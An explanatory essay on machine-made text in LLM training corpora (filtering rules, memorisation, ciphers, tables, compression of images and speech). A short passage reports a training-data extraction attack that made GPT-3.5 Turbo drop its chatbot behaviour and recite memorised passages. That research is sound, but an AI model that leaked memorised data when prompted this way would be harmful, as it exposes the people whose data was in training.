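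The evidence that machines did the translating is indirect. An automatic measure of translation quality fell from an average of 74.5 for sentences that appeared in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more. People rarely translate a cheaply produced advice article into eight languages, so low-quality translations into many languages suggest that software produced them. The researchers looked up a sample of the English sentences with the most translations and found that most came from low-quality articles that seemed to have been written in English. The problem is therefore much greater in the languages that receive the translations. The average sentence appeared in 8.6 languages for the ten languages with the least data, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most.

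### Text that never reaches the filters

Some text is lost in crawling, before developers clean anything. In the 2021 snapshot that Foppiano studied, Common Crawl stored only the first MiB (about a million bytes) of each file. This truncated 23 per cent of the PDFs, which held 63 per cent of the PDF collection's text. He recreated the truncated files and ran two common text extractors on them. One recovered 11.4 per cent of the files' original text and the other 1.4 per cent, so a developer using either would have lost more than half of the collection's text.

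Common Crawl raised the limit to 5 MiB in March 2025. Foppiano calculated that this would still truncate files containing 30 per cent of the text. These probably include long reports with data tables at the back. Some developers, however, download the complete files from their original sites.

### Sentence-like lines in C4

C4's filtering rules are meant to keep natural English. They kept a line only if it ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop and had at least three words. They removed pages with placeholder text, any word from a list of obscenities, or fewer than five sentences. They also removed pages that a language classifier did not rate at least 99 per cent likely to be English.

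These rules remove a lot of machine-made text. The Rocket League log line in the previous section ends in a digit, so C4 would drop it. The temperature reading "06:00 11.2" fails twice, because it has only two words and no full stop. But the same reading passes if a weather site's software prints it as a sentence:

```
At 06:00 the temperature was 11.2 °C.
```

The cleaning rules check whether text looks like sentences, so they can keep sentences written by programs. A page with five such sentences could stay in the corpus, and so could a bot's article about a Norwegian mountain or a machine-translated patent. A sentence can also contain an identifier, as in "Device 3f2b8c1e went offline at 14:02."

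Dodge and colleagues report that the English part of the snapshot had 1.4 trillion tokens in 1.1 billion documents before cleaning, and that the finished corpus had 156 billion tokens in 365 million documents. C4 therefore kept about a third of the documents but only about a ninth of the tokens. The first count already excludes pages in other languages, so the language classifier didn't contribute to this reduction. The list of obscenities accounts for only 42 billion of the lost tokens. The rest presumably included logs and tables, but also menus, headings and other short lines that people wrote, so the totals don't show how much machine-made text there was.

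According to *Dolma* (2024), the cleaning software for Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 instead used a simple language model to score how closely each web page resembled Wikipedia. A page of hexadecimal should score badly, but fluent AI prose should score well, as should an encyclopedia article that a bot assembled from a template.

Cleaning can therefore increase the share of AI prose. Suppose 24 per cent of the pages a developer collects contain AI text, and the filters discard half of the human pages but only a quarter of the AI pages. The share rises to 32 per cent. If the filters instead discard a quarter of the human pages and half of the AI pages, it falls to 17 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show why a figure for the web can't be assumed to hold for a training corpus.

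### Repeated log lines in Llama 3

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a rule aimed specifically at logs. The developers first divided their web text into batches of 30 million documents and deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch. This removes cookie warnings and menus, and it would also remove forum templates like the one that occurs 180,000 times in the Pile. It doesn't remove a log line that is long and unique, so Meta added a test for repetition inside a line. The test measures how much of the line consists of word sequences that occur more than once. Here are two invented lines:

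```
retry failed retry failed retry failed retry failed
10:42:07 job 8817 finished in 3.2 s, next job 8818
```

In the first line, every sequence of three words occurs three times, so the rule would probably delete it. The second line repeats no sequence of three words, and its time and job numbers make it unique, so both rules would keep it. It is also the better line to learn from, because a model can work out that 8818 follows 8817. The two rules mostly remove logs that repeat word for word and keep logs with timestamps and counters.

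A further rule deals with whole documents. It compares how often each token occurs in a document with how often it occurs in the corpus, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(t) log₂ (p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the frequency of token t in the document and q(t) is its frequency in the corpus. If the frequencies match for every token, D is zero. A document that uses only 16 tokens, all equally often, has a D of about 6 bits if each of those tokens makes up 0.1 per cent of the corpus. A page of pure hexadecimal could therefore stand out clearly, but a long forum thread containing ten lines of log would not, because most of its tokens come from ordinary words.

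Meta used separate procedures to find pages about code and mathematics, since their tokens differ so much from those of ordinary prose. One target was code mixed with natural language, so a help page where someone pastes a program, its error log and a question has a good chance of staying in the data. Meta also trained classifiers to judge page quality, and these may well have removed many bare logs that the simpler rules missed.

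### Encoded data and data files in The Stack v2

Developers apply stricter rules to collections of program code. The developers of the first StarCoder model asked people to check that sampled files seemed to be "normal code written by humans". *StarCoder* (2023) also describes filters for JSON and YAML, two formats that often hold data. These filters were meant to remove most of the data files, which implies that some stayed.

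*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) gives exact limits for the successor. These are the main rules, with examples of what can still pass each one:

| Rule | What it removes | What can pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Files of more than 100,000 lines; in most languages, files with a line of more than 1,000 characters | Generated code with lines of normal length |
| Notices | Files with a phrase such as "automatically generated" in the first five lines | Generated files with no such notice |
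| Letters | Files in which fewer than 25% of characters are letters | Numbers with long labels |
| Encodings | Files with an encoded string of more than 1,024 characters, or in which encoded strings fill more than half of the file | Short encoded strings in a longer file |
| Data formats | JSON, YAML and plain text files of more than 512 lines | Shorter data files |

The base64 search matches unbroken runs of at least 64 characters. A commit hash has 40, and hyphens divide a UUID into shorter pieces, so neither would count as encoded data on its own. Even a longer string, such as a 700-byte icon that takes up 936 characters in base64, could stay in a web page if the rest of the page was long enough and had enough visible text.

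The rule about letters has an odd effect on measurements. A file of bare temperature readings contains no letters and fails. The same readings can pass if each one has a label:

```
{"time": "06:00", "temperature": 11.2},
```

About 38 per cent of the characters in this line are letters. With one reading per line, a file could hold about three weeks of hourly temperatures within the 512-line limit. A picture stored as a plain list of brightness values could have fitted under the Pile's size limit for GitHub files, but it would fail the rule about letters.

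Large data files seem to have taken up much of the collection before filtering. Across 32 popular languages, filtering shrank the collection from 6,457 GB to 1,923 GB, a loss of 70 per cent, but removed only a third of the files. For SQL, a language for working with databases, it removed 87 per cent of the bytes but only 15 per cent of the files. The removed SQL files averaged about 320 kB, compared with about 8 kB for those that remained. Many of the large files were probably copies of whole databases, which people often store as long lists of SQL commands.

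*OpenCoder* (2024) describes rules that target files with too high a proportion of hexadecimal characters, or of characters in strings longer than 20 characters, which are often base64, hashes or web addresses. A single hash in a long program barely changes either proportion, so the program stays in the training data with the hash in it.

### Machine-made text that developers add on purpose

These rules remove some machine output, but developers deliberately add other kinds. The Stack v2 includes 4.6 million Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, written notes and the results of running the code, and its developers kept the results. For example, when a person types "print(17 * 23)" in a notebook and runs it, the computer calculates the "391" that appears below.

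They also added data to notebooks from Kaggle, a data science site. When they could download the table a notebook used, they put a summary of its columns and four sample rows at the top of the notebook. For some programs, they included an intermediate representation, a form that a compiler produces between source code and machine instructions. They did this to help the model learn rarer programming languages, which have less human-written code.

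Developers also use language models to rewrite web pages, and models trained on the rewritten text can score higher. Essential AI compared several mathematics collections by using each one for the last part of a small model's training. The model answered 9.8 per cent of grade-school problems correctly after training on the best tenth of the web pages in a collection called MegaMath, and 27.3 per cent after training on a version in which Llama 3.3 had rewritten selected pages. The two versions also used different methods to select pages, so the rewriting may not explain the whole difference.

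Synthetic text that developers add should in principle be easier to measure than machine-made web text, because developers know what they put in. But, as with the Pile, the result depends on whether they count each text once or every time the model trains on it. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text and 1 trillion of synthetic text, and trains on the synthetic part three times. Synthetic text is then 9 per cent of the collection and 23 per cent of what the model trains on. Anyone comparing the shares in two model reports needs to know how each was counted.

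A breakdown by subject doesn't show how much of the text is machine-made either. For Llama 3, Meta reports about 50 per cent general knowledge, 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in other languages. A token in the mathematics portion could come from a textbook or from a program that generates exercises. The same is true of code in newer corpora, such as the partly synthetic one for Mellum2.

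### How much text is 0.01 per cent?

Very small shares can still be large amounts. Llama 3's biggest model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion, a kind of sequence that makes up 0.01 per cent accounts for

0.0001 × 15,000,000,000,000 = 1,500,000,000 tokens.

If an hourly temperature reading takes about eight tokens, that is enough for roughly 190 million readings, or more than 21,000 years of readings from one station. In C4, the same share would be about 16 million tokens, enough for a little over 200 years of readings.

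Reading samples from a corpus is not a good way to find something this rare. If one document in 10,000 contains a certain kind of sequence, someone who reads 1,000 documents at random has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. They would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and even more if the rare material is concentrated in a few very long documents, as the text in Foppiano's PDFs is.

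## Does meeting a kind of sequence in training explain success at predicting it?

A corpus of trillions of tokens probably contains examples of almost every familiar kind of machine-made sequence, but that alone doesn't explain why a model predicts one well. The model may have memorised the exact string in the test. Or it may have learned what such strings usually look like, or a rule that produces them, and applied that to a string that wasn't in its training data. A tester can help distinguish these explanations by altering the string slightly, or by replacing a common pattern with a rare one of the same difficulty.

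### Random strings that GPT-2 could recite

Random strings give the clearest evidence of memorisation, because they have no pattern from which a model could work them out. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated hundreds of thousands of passages with the largest version of GPT-2 and looked for ones that the model predicted unusually well. One of their methods compared GPT-2's loss on a passage with the passage's size after compression by the program zlib. A passage that repeats one phrase is easy both to predict and to compress. If GPT-2 predicts a passage well but zlib can hardly compress it, the passage is more likely to be copied from the training data.

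"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" selected 1,800 passages generated by GPT-2, using 18 combinations of methods. OpenAI compared them with GPT-2's training text and confirmed that 604 were memorised. News was the largest group, with 109 passages, but 79 were logs or error reports, 35 contained high-entropy strings such as UUIDs and base64, and 10 were lists of numbers. The search favoured unusual strings, so these proportions are weak evidence of how common each kind was in the corpus. The matches do show that GPT-2's training text included logs and identifiers, which was uncertain from its glitch tokens alone.

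One of the random strings was 87 characters long and appeared ten times, all in a single document. If its characters came from the 64 symbols of base64, a model that had not been trained on it would have a total loss of about 520 bits on it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text about 12 times, so GPT-2 was trained on the string roughly 120 times.

Carlini and colleagues also found a document that listed links to Reddit posts, some of them many times. Each link contained a six-character code that would be very hard to guess. They gave GPT-2 the standard opening of these links and sampled 10,000 continuations. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), produced every link that appeared at least 33 times, but none of the links they report that appeared 17 or fewer times. A medium-sized version produced half as many links, and the smallest produced none. Larger models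 can therefore reproduce a sequence after less repetition. Filters such as Meta's rule against repeated lines reduce the repetition in a newer model's training data.

Memorisation fully explains a model's success at predicting a UUID it has memorised, but the model's loss on a new UUID should rise to the entropy rate. Exposure to a kind of string can help a model predict new examples only to the extent that they share features with the ones it has seen, such as the fixed hyphens in a UUID.

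### Recitation that ordinary use does not reveal

Later work showed that memorisation is easy to underestimate. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, counted a passage as memorised if a model generated at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in a large collection of web text. For nine models with public training data, between 0.16 and 1.4 per cent of generated tokens belonged to such copies. These rates leave out many machine-made sequences, because the researchers discarded strings with low entropy, including lists of numbers.

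GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, seemed to have memorised much less. Only 0.02 per cent of its output was copied when the researchers used the earlier method. They then found a way to make it stop behaving like a chatbot, and it produced copies about 150 times as often. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages. Some contained web addresses with random parts, and one was an exact bitcoin address, which is effectively random.

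Even a very large sample of a model's output misses most of what the model can recite. Earlier researchers had listed 5,010 training passages that one model, trained on the Pile, could complete exactly when given their real openings. Nasr and colleagues generated several hundred billion tokens from the same model without using those openings, and the output contained only 1,799 of the passages. Failing to make a model recite a string is therefore weak evidence that the string was absent from its training data.

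Many models can complete only about 1 per cent of their training text word for word when given the preceding 50 or so tokens. Training on the rest also changed their weights, but they mostly learned something more general from it than an exact copy.

### Digits of pi

The digits of pi look random, but a short program can compute them, so a model that predicts them might seem to have found the rule. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "3.14159" and took its most probable continuation, it got the first 25 digits right. With the prompt "pi is 3.14159", it got 799 right. When they put the first digits of the constant e before this second prompt, it got 824 right.

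GPT-2's success at giving the digits of pi depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, as one would expect if it was recalling a page that lists the digits. A program that calculates pi gives the same digits whatever words come before them. A model could also recall the Lucas numbers, or any other rule-based sequence that people have posted, without calculating it.

### Memorised tables

Tables of measurements are harder to judge than random strings, because they contain both noise and real patterns. A model could predict that a large flower has long petals without having seen that flower before. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, therefore tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could reproduce details that nobody could infer. They used four tests:

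- The header test shows the model the first rows of a file and asks for the next ones exactly.
- The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file.
- The feature completion test gives all of a row except one highly distinctive value, such as a name or a measurement with many decimal places.
- The first token test asks only for the beginning of the next row, and compares the model's accuracy with always guessing the most common beginning.

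They applied these to six datasets that were freely available online before 2021. Both models passed the header test on all six. For four of them, including a well-known table of iris flower measurements and a list of Titanic passengers, at least one other test also found memorisation. The first rows of a table are easier to memorise because people often print them in Jupyter notebooks, which The Stack v2 kept with their results. The tests found no memorisation on five datasets that were not freely available before 2022.

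Bordt and colleagues then measured how much this memory helped with prediction. The prompt contained 20 rows with their answers, for example whether each passenger survived, and the model had to supply the answer for another row. They also altered the tables in ways that left the problem almost the same. These are GPT-4's results on two memorised datasets and two with no sign of memorisation:

| Dataset | Original | Some digits changed | Columns renamed, numbers rounded | Names and scales removed |
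|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (memorised) | 96% | 82% | 80% | 65% |
| Wine (memorised) | 96% | 95% | 87% | 90% |
| FICO credit data | 67% | 67% | 68% | 59% |
| ACS Travel survey | 62% | 62% | 65% | 48% |

Across the five memorised datasets in this experiment, accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points from the original tables to the renamed, rounded ones. The Titanic table accounts for half of that fall. The same changes made little difference on datasets the model had not memorised, so the fall probably comes from the model no longer recognising the rows. On the altered Titanic table, GPT-4 did about as well as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, which scored 79 per cent.

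The last column shows that removing the column names and the natural scales of the numbers reduced accuracy on the unmemorised datasets too. A model can use what people have written about shipwrecks when the columns are labelled as a passenger's sex and ticket class, but not when they are called X1 and X2. So part of the model's success on new tables came from facts about the world learned in training, even though it had probably never seen the rows.

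A model can also learn the overall structure of a dataset without memorising its rows. GPT-3.5 showed no sign of having memorised random rows of a table of California house prices, but when Bordt and colleagues gave it the dataset's name and column names, it generated rows that were not copies but had the right relationships between columns. Someone who tested only for memorised rows would have missed this kind of help from training.

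To remove memory and world knowledge together, the researchers made artificial data. Each example was a list of random numbers, x, and its label depended on a hidden list of random weights, z:

y = 1 if x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ + … + x_d z_d ≥ 0, and y = 0 otherwise.

The researchers drew the numbers and weights themselves, so no corpus could have contained the answers. With two numbers per example and 20 labelled examples, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about as well as logistic regression. With more numbers per example, the language models fell behind. With eight, GPT-4 kept improving as the prompt grew to 200 examples but needed more data than logistic regression, while GPT-3.5 improved very little.

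These models date from 2023 or soon after, so their accuracy doesn't show what current models can do. The design still separates recognition of the data from other sources of success, which an ordinary test score would combine. GPT-4 scored 96 per cent on the Titanic data partly because it recognised the rows, but its success on the artificial data had to come from the examples in the prompt and whatever general methods it had learned.

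### Stock prices before and after the cutoff

Another test is to compare how well a model predicts a time series before and after its training cutoff. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the values of several financial series on 20 successive days and asked for the next value. Its average error on the NASDAQ share index was 0.07 per cent in 2020, before its cutoff, and 1.30 per cent in 2022, after it. Repeating the previous day's value would have been slightly more accurate in 2022, with an error of 1.20 per cent.

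*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) reports a larger study with GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. The researchers asked the model for the closing value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, on every trading day from 1990 to February 2025. One version of the prompt gave only the date, and another also gave the two previous closing values.

| What the prompt gave | Average error before cutoff | Average error after | Direction right before | Direction right after |
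|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | 0.61% | 16.87% | 81% | 46% |
| Date and two previous values | 0.50% | 0.64% | 81% | 54% |

When the model was given only a date, its success before the cutoff can hardly be anything but recall. After the cutoff its answers were nearly all too low, presumably because the market had risen and it had no way to know. In the second row, GPT-4o's errors were almost the same size on both sides of the cutoff, but an index seldom moves far in a day, so copying the previous day's value already gives a small error. Copying is much less help in predicting whether the index will rise or fall, and GPT-4o lost its advantage on that measure after the cutoff. Its 54 per cent accuracy over the 319 days after the cutoff is no better than guessing.

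GPT-4o's errors on monthly changes in American employment averaged 66 per cent over the whole period before its training cutoff, but 0.00 per cent over the last ten years of that period. After the cutoff, the average error was 97 per cent. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that the model remembered the later pre-cutoff figures better because they appear more densely in the training corpus.

Telling the model to ignore what it learned about later years doesn't solve the problem. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010, then asked whether economic growth in each quarter was above 2.5 per cent. It answered correctly for 97.6 per cent of the quarters before the cutoff and 98.0 per cent of those after it. They also argue that a low score under such an instruction would prove little, since a model might have memorised the outcomes and be imitating a worse forecaster.

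More generally, they prove that nobody can work out a model's forecasting skill from its answers about outcomes it has seen, because both recall and skill could produce the same answers. This is a good reason to distrust any successful forecast of an event before the cutoff, but it doesn't show that the model has no skill. The direction of tomorrow's stock market is close to unpredictable for everyone, so even an excellent general predictor would score near 50 per cent after the cutoff. Stock prices are therefore a poor test of whether a model can infer a pattern, though they are very good for exposing memorisation.

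Other researchers have tried to separate forecasting skill from memorisation. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of how much a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests models on economic figures before official agencies release them, so the models cannot recall the answers.

### Common and rare ciphers

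Memorisation can't explain success on a new string, but practice with similar strings might. To test this, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares equally difficult tasks that differ in how often they appear in web text. Its best example is the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 2, "cat" becomes "ecv", and with a shift of 13 it becomes "png". The same simple method decodes all 25 possible shifts.

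People don't use the shifts equally often. Internet forum users conventionally use a shift of 13 to hide text such as spoilers. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining how the cipher works. The researchers searched C4 for mentions of shift ciphers, checked the results by hand, and found that these three shifts were the most common. A shift of 13 appeared more than a hundred times as often as a shift of 12.

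They then gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a hundred encoded sentences for every shift, with the size of the shift and a worked example in the prompt. GPT-4 correctly decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded under 3 per cent with every other shift, including 2 per cent with a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 decoded 21 per cent with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

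This is strong evidence that GPT-4 wasn't using the general method, since anyone who can count back one letter and three letters can also count back two. A model that had learned a separate table of letter pairs for each common shift would produce this pattern. GPT-4's mistakes also fit this explanation. With a shift of 13, its wrong answers differed from the right ones by only a few letters on average. With a shift of 10, it often wrote a famous quotation unrelated to the message.

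The corpus counts are approximate. McCoy and colleagues counted documents that mention a cipher, whether or not they contain any encoded text, and they had to assume that C4 resembles the private training data of the GPT models. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained more explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts than C4.

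GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the content of the message. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences but only 13 per cent of sentences with unusual words in a scrambled order. When the correct answer was an odd sentence, it often replaced a word with a more likely one, writing "a bridge of their own" where the message contained "owl". This tendency is a handicap in tests on non-human sequences, because the correct continuation of a symbol pattern is often very unlikely in ordinary text.

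### Common and rare arithmetic

The same effect appears in arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues asked the models to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, and then to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. The calculations are about equally hard, but the first converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so web text contains many examples of its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 got 33 per cent of the answers right on the temperature formula and none on the altered one. The scores were 44 per cent and zero when the researchers chose inputs that gave both formulas the same correct outputs, so the difference doesn't come from some answers being more familiar than others.

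Scoring only exact answers can hide partial success. For an input of 328, the altered formula gives 490.2, and GPT-4 answered 457.6. That counts as a complete failure, but the answer has the right first digit and is within 7 per cent of the correct value. Under log loss, the model could get partial credit if it assigned a high probability to a leading 4.

The frequency of individual numbers also matters when a model counts. The researchers asked for the number of words or letters in a list, and measured how often each number from 1 to 100 appears in C4. Both models were more accurate when the correct count was a common number, even after the researchers statistically adjusted for the number's size. In one example, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. A model that favors common numbers could do well on a number series whose next term happens to be common,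 whether or not it has found the rule.

Sorting helps separate the effect of frequency from the difficulty of reversing an order. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but only 32 per cent in reverse. C4 mentions ascending and descending order at much closer rates, and GPT-4 sorted 82 per cent of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order. The similar scores for numbers suggest that reversing an order is not hard in itself.

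### How far reasoning models narrowed the gap

OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) was an early reasoning model, which writes out a long series of hidden steps before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it many of the same tasks, and the gaps between common and rare versions almost vanished. GPT-4 had formed acronyms correctly 76 per cent of the time from the first letters of words and 3 per cent of the time from the second letters. On the same two tasks, o1-preview scored 100 and 99.9 per cent.

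Scores near 100 per cent can't show much about the effect of frequency, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. In the cipher task, it did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 on ordinary sentences, but better with 13, the more common shift, on unusual or scrambled ones. Its accuracy on the shift cipher still depended on how probable the message was, ranging from 92 per cent for the most probable sentences to 47 per cent for the least probable.

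The length of the hidden steps is another measure of difficulty. On acronyms and ciphers, o1-preview used far more tokens for the rare version than for the common one, even where it was equally accurate. On the other three tasks, it used about the same number for both. A rare pattern can therefore require more tokens without lowering accuracy.

The improvement has two plausible explanations. Writing out steps lets a model break an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones, such as finding the letter two places before "k", so it could decode a rare shift without having practised that whole shift. OpenAI also trained o1 to solve reasoning problems but hasn't published the details, so the model may have had more practice with puzzles like these. Better scores on rare patterns are good evidence of a more general ability only if the patterns stayed rare in the new training data.

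Models have improved a great deal since September 2024, and the remaining gaps on these short tasks may well have closed. But equal scores would not prove that frequency had stopped mattering, because o1-preview's gap came back as soon as the problems were hard enough to cause mistakes.

### Success on rare patterns

A rough way to summarise these comparisons is to ask what share of a model's success disappears when a common pattern is replaced by a rare one:

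E = (c − r) / (c − g)

Here c is accuracy on the common version, r is accuracy on the rare version, and g is the accuracy of guessing. For tasks that require a whole sentence or a whole sorted list, g is practically zero. GPT-4's results from *Embers of Autoregression* then give:

| Common and rare versions | c | r | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32; multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% | 100% |
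| Shift of 1; shift of 2 | 82% | 2% | 98% |
| First-letter acronyms; second-letter acronyms | 76% | 3% | 96% |
| Pig Latin; an invented version | 39% | 13% | 67% |
| Alphabetical order; reverse order | 80% | 32% | 60% |

On the acronym task, E drops from 96 per cent for GPT-4 to 0.1 per cent for o1-preview. The corpus largely explains GPT-4's success on that task, but it doesn't explain o1-preview's unless second-letter acronyms had become common in o1-preview's training.

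A large E shows that exposure helps, but not that it explains the remaining success. GPT-4 put a third of the word lists into correct reverse order, which it could not have done by guessing. But the phrase "in reverse alphabetical order" appears 629 times in C4, so the model could have learned this rare pattern from those examples.

The Pig Latin result is harder to explain that way. Pig Latin moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". McCoy and colleagues invented a version that adds "uv" instead, and GPT-4 converted 13 per cent of sentences perfectly. It can't have copied those answers, and it's very unlikely to have been trained on that version. But its training data probably included many examples of moving consonants, and the prompt specified the new ending. The result shows that a model can combine a familiar operation with a new detail.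 Whether this counts as corpus imitation depends on how broadly one defines a kind of pattern.

It also tests whether a model can follow a rule rather than find one, because the prompts for the ciphers, acronyms and formulas all stated what to do. In most non-human tests, the model sees only the sequence and has to infer the rule. The artificial data in *Elephants Never Forget* are closer to this, because the prompt gave labelled examples and no formula. A model relying on memorised strings would have scored only at chance on these data, so the models' success is clear evidence against memorisation. It is weaker evidence against the broader corpus-imitation account, since the web contains many tables in which a label depends on a few numbers.

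GPT-4 scored 2 per cent when decoding a shift of 2, so it didn't apply the general method in that test, but it may still have been able to carry out each step. It had to produce the decoded sentence directly, while o1-preview could work through the letters first. Failure in one format is therefore weaker evidence for pure imitation than failure in several, including one that lets the model work through the steps first.

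All of these studies are also limited because nobody assigned the frequencies at random. People write more about patterns that are useful or easy to explain, and companies may train chatbots further on the same popular tasks after pretraining. The matched pairs rule out many differences in difficulty, but they can't show how much of a model's accuracy came from particular documents. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that it would have been better to insert datasets into the training corpus at random. That experiment would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data contained the pattern.

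## Could the training data account for success on images, sound, number series and abstract patterns?

A corpus that lacks the exact string used in a non-human test may still contain other strings in the same format, or output from the same generator in a different format, such as a photograph encoded in base64 on a web page. Researchers have tested language models on photographs, speech, puzzles, forecasts and random processes, and prior exposure is a much more plausible explanation for success on some of these tests than on others.

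### How a predictor becomes a compressor

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used language models to compress photographs and recordings of speech. If a sender and a receiver have the same model, the sender only has to send what the model couldn't predict. A model with a lower log loss therefore produces a smaller file.

The method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to the model's probabilities. In the paper's example, the message is AIXI. The model gives A a probability of 0.45 as the first letter, so the sender keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. Within that part, the model gives 0.2 to another A and 0.6 to I, so the second letter narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36. After all four letters, the interval runs from 0.322 to 0.341, and the sender transmits a short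 binary number for a point inside it, 0101010. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and uses the number to recover the letters.

The width of the last interval is the product of the four probabilities, about 0.019, and −log₂ 0.019 is 5.7 bits. The code has seven bits because it must be a whole number of binary digits and must fit entirely inside the interval. This overhead stays the same size however long the message is, so for a long message the compressed size is practically equal to the total log loss. An uncompressed byte takes 8 bits, which gives

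compression rate = L / 8,

where L is the log loss in bits per byte. A rate of 50 per cent means that the model needed 4 bits for each byte. Random bytes can't go below 100 per cent on average.

### Photographs and speech as nonsense text

Delétang and colleagues took the photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and cut out greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels. They stored each pixel's brightness as one byte, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so each patch took 2,048 bytes. They also cut audiobook recordings into 2,048-byte pieces, with one byte per sample. Each dataset totalled 1 GB, and the model processed each patch or audio piece independently.

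The models accept only text, so the researchers halved each number, dropped any remainder and used the character with the resulting code. For example, four pixels with brightness 130, 132, 133 and 131 become 65, 66, 66 and 65, which is "ABBA". A patch of sky therefore reached the model as a long string of letters and punctuation, with nothing to show it was a picture. Halving drops one bit from each byte, so the researchers added those bits back to the compressed size.

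These are the main results, as compressed size divided by original size:

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 100.8% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 10.2% | 54.7% | 23.6% | 101.6% |
| Chinchilla 1B | 11.3% | 62.2% | 24.9% | 108.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 103.2% |
| PNG (whole dataset) | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 100.0% |
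| FLAC (2,048-byte pieces) | 88.9% | 60.9% | 30.3% | 107.2% |
| Small model trained on Wikipedia (3.2M) | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 224.0% |

DeepMind trained the largest of its Chinchilla language models on text, but the model compressed images better than PNG, a standard image format, and speech better than FLAC, a standard audio format.

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla 70B, 43.4 per cent on images and 16.4 per cent on speech. Both are exactly 4.6 points below the figures in the table, so the researchers may have changed how they counted some fixed overhead. Chinchilla beats PNG and FLAC on either set of figures.

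However, PNG is not a very demanding standard. LZMA2, a general-purpose file compressor, reduced the whole image dataset to 57.9 per cent of its original size, slightly better than PNG. The rates also leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla 70B takes up about 140 GB, so it would be useless for storing 1 GB of pictures. Leaving out the model's size doesn't matter for measuring prediction, but it means the rates don't count what the model had already learned.

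### Could Chinchilla have learned this from its corpus?

Memorisation is a very poor explanation for this success. Photographs on the web are nearly always compressed, whereas Delétang and colleagues halved the brightness values and turned them into text characters, which produced strings that nobody had a reason to publish. Chinchilla's training data came from websites, Wikipedia, GitHub and books, and the researchers say it is "possible (but unlikely)" that some websites had encoded images or audio as text. Uncompressed pictures small enough to fit in a GitHub file would normally be lists of decimal numbers, so a model that had learned from them would still have to apply the pattern to characters.

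The corpus could also have helped in a more general way, by training the model to predict that a series will change gradually. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, just as neighbouring readings in a temperature table have similar values. Suppose every pixel was within eight levels of the one before it, and a predictor gave equal probability to those 17 values. It would need log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, per pixel, which is a compression rate of 51 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because real photographs have sharper edges as well as long, even stretches, but it suggests that a model could get close to 48 per cent without having learned anything about what photographs show.

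Gradual change is harder to follow in this format than in a list of numbers. As a patch gets darker, its characters go from "A" to "@" to "?", an order that follows their numerical codes and has no meaning in ordinary writing. Chinchilla may have learned the order from tables of character codes in its training data, or inferred from the start of each patch which characters tend to follow which. The paper gives some evidence of learning from the prompt, since compression rates for most kinds of data fell quickly as the models processed more of each piece.

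Delétang and colleagues also had the models generate data. Given the first half of each row of a photograph, Chinchilla 70B produced second halves that were incoherent but much less noisy than those from the compressor gzip. Its continuations of speech fell into repeating loops. We would expect a model that relies heavily on copying to loop, although small errors also build up when a model continues from its own output.

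### Why the small models failed

The researchers also trained three small models only on 100 million bytes of Wikipedia. When used to compress images and speech, all three made the data larger. The biggest model used about 17 bits per byte on images, while assigning equal probability to every byte value would have used only 8. The model must have made confident but wrong predictions, and 2,048 bytes of image data were not enough to correct them.

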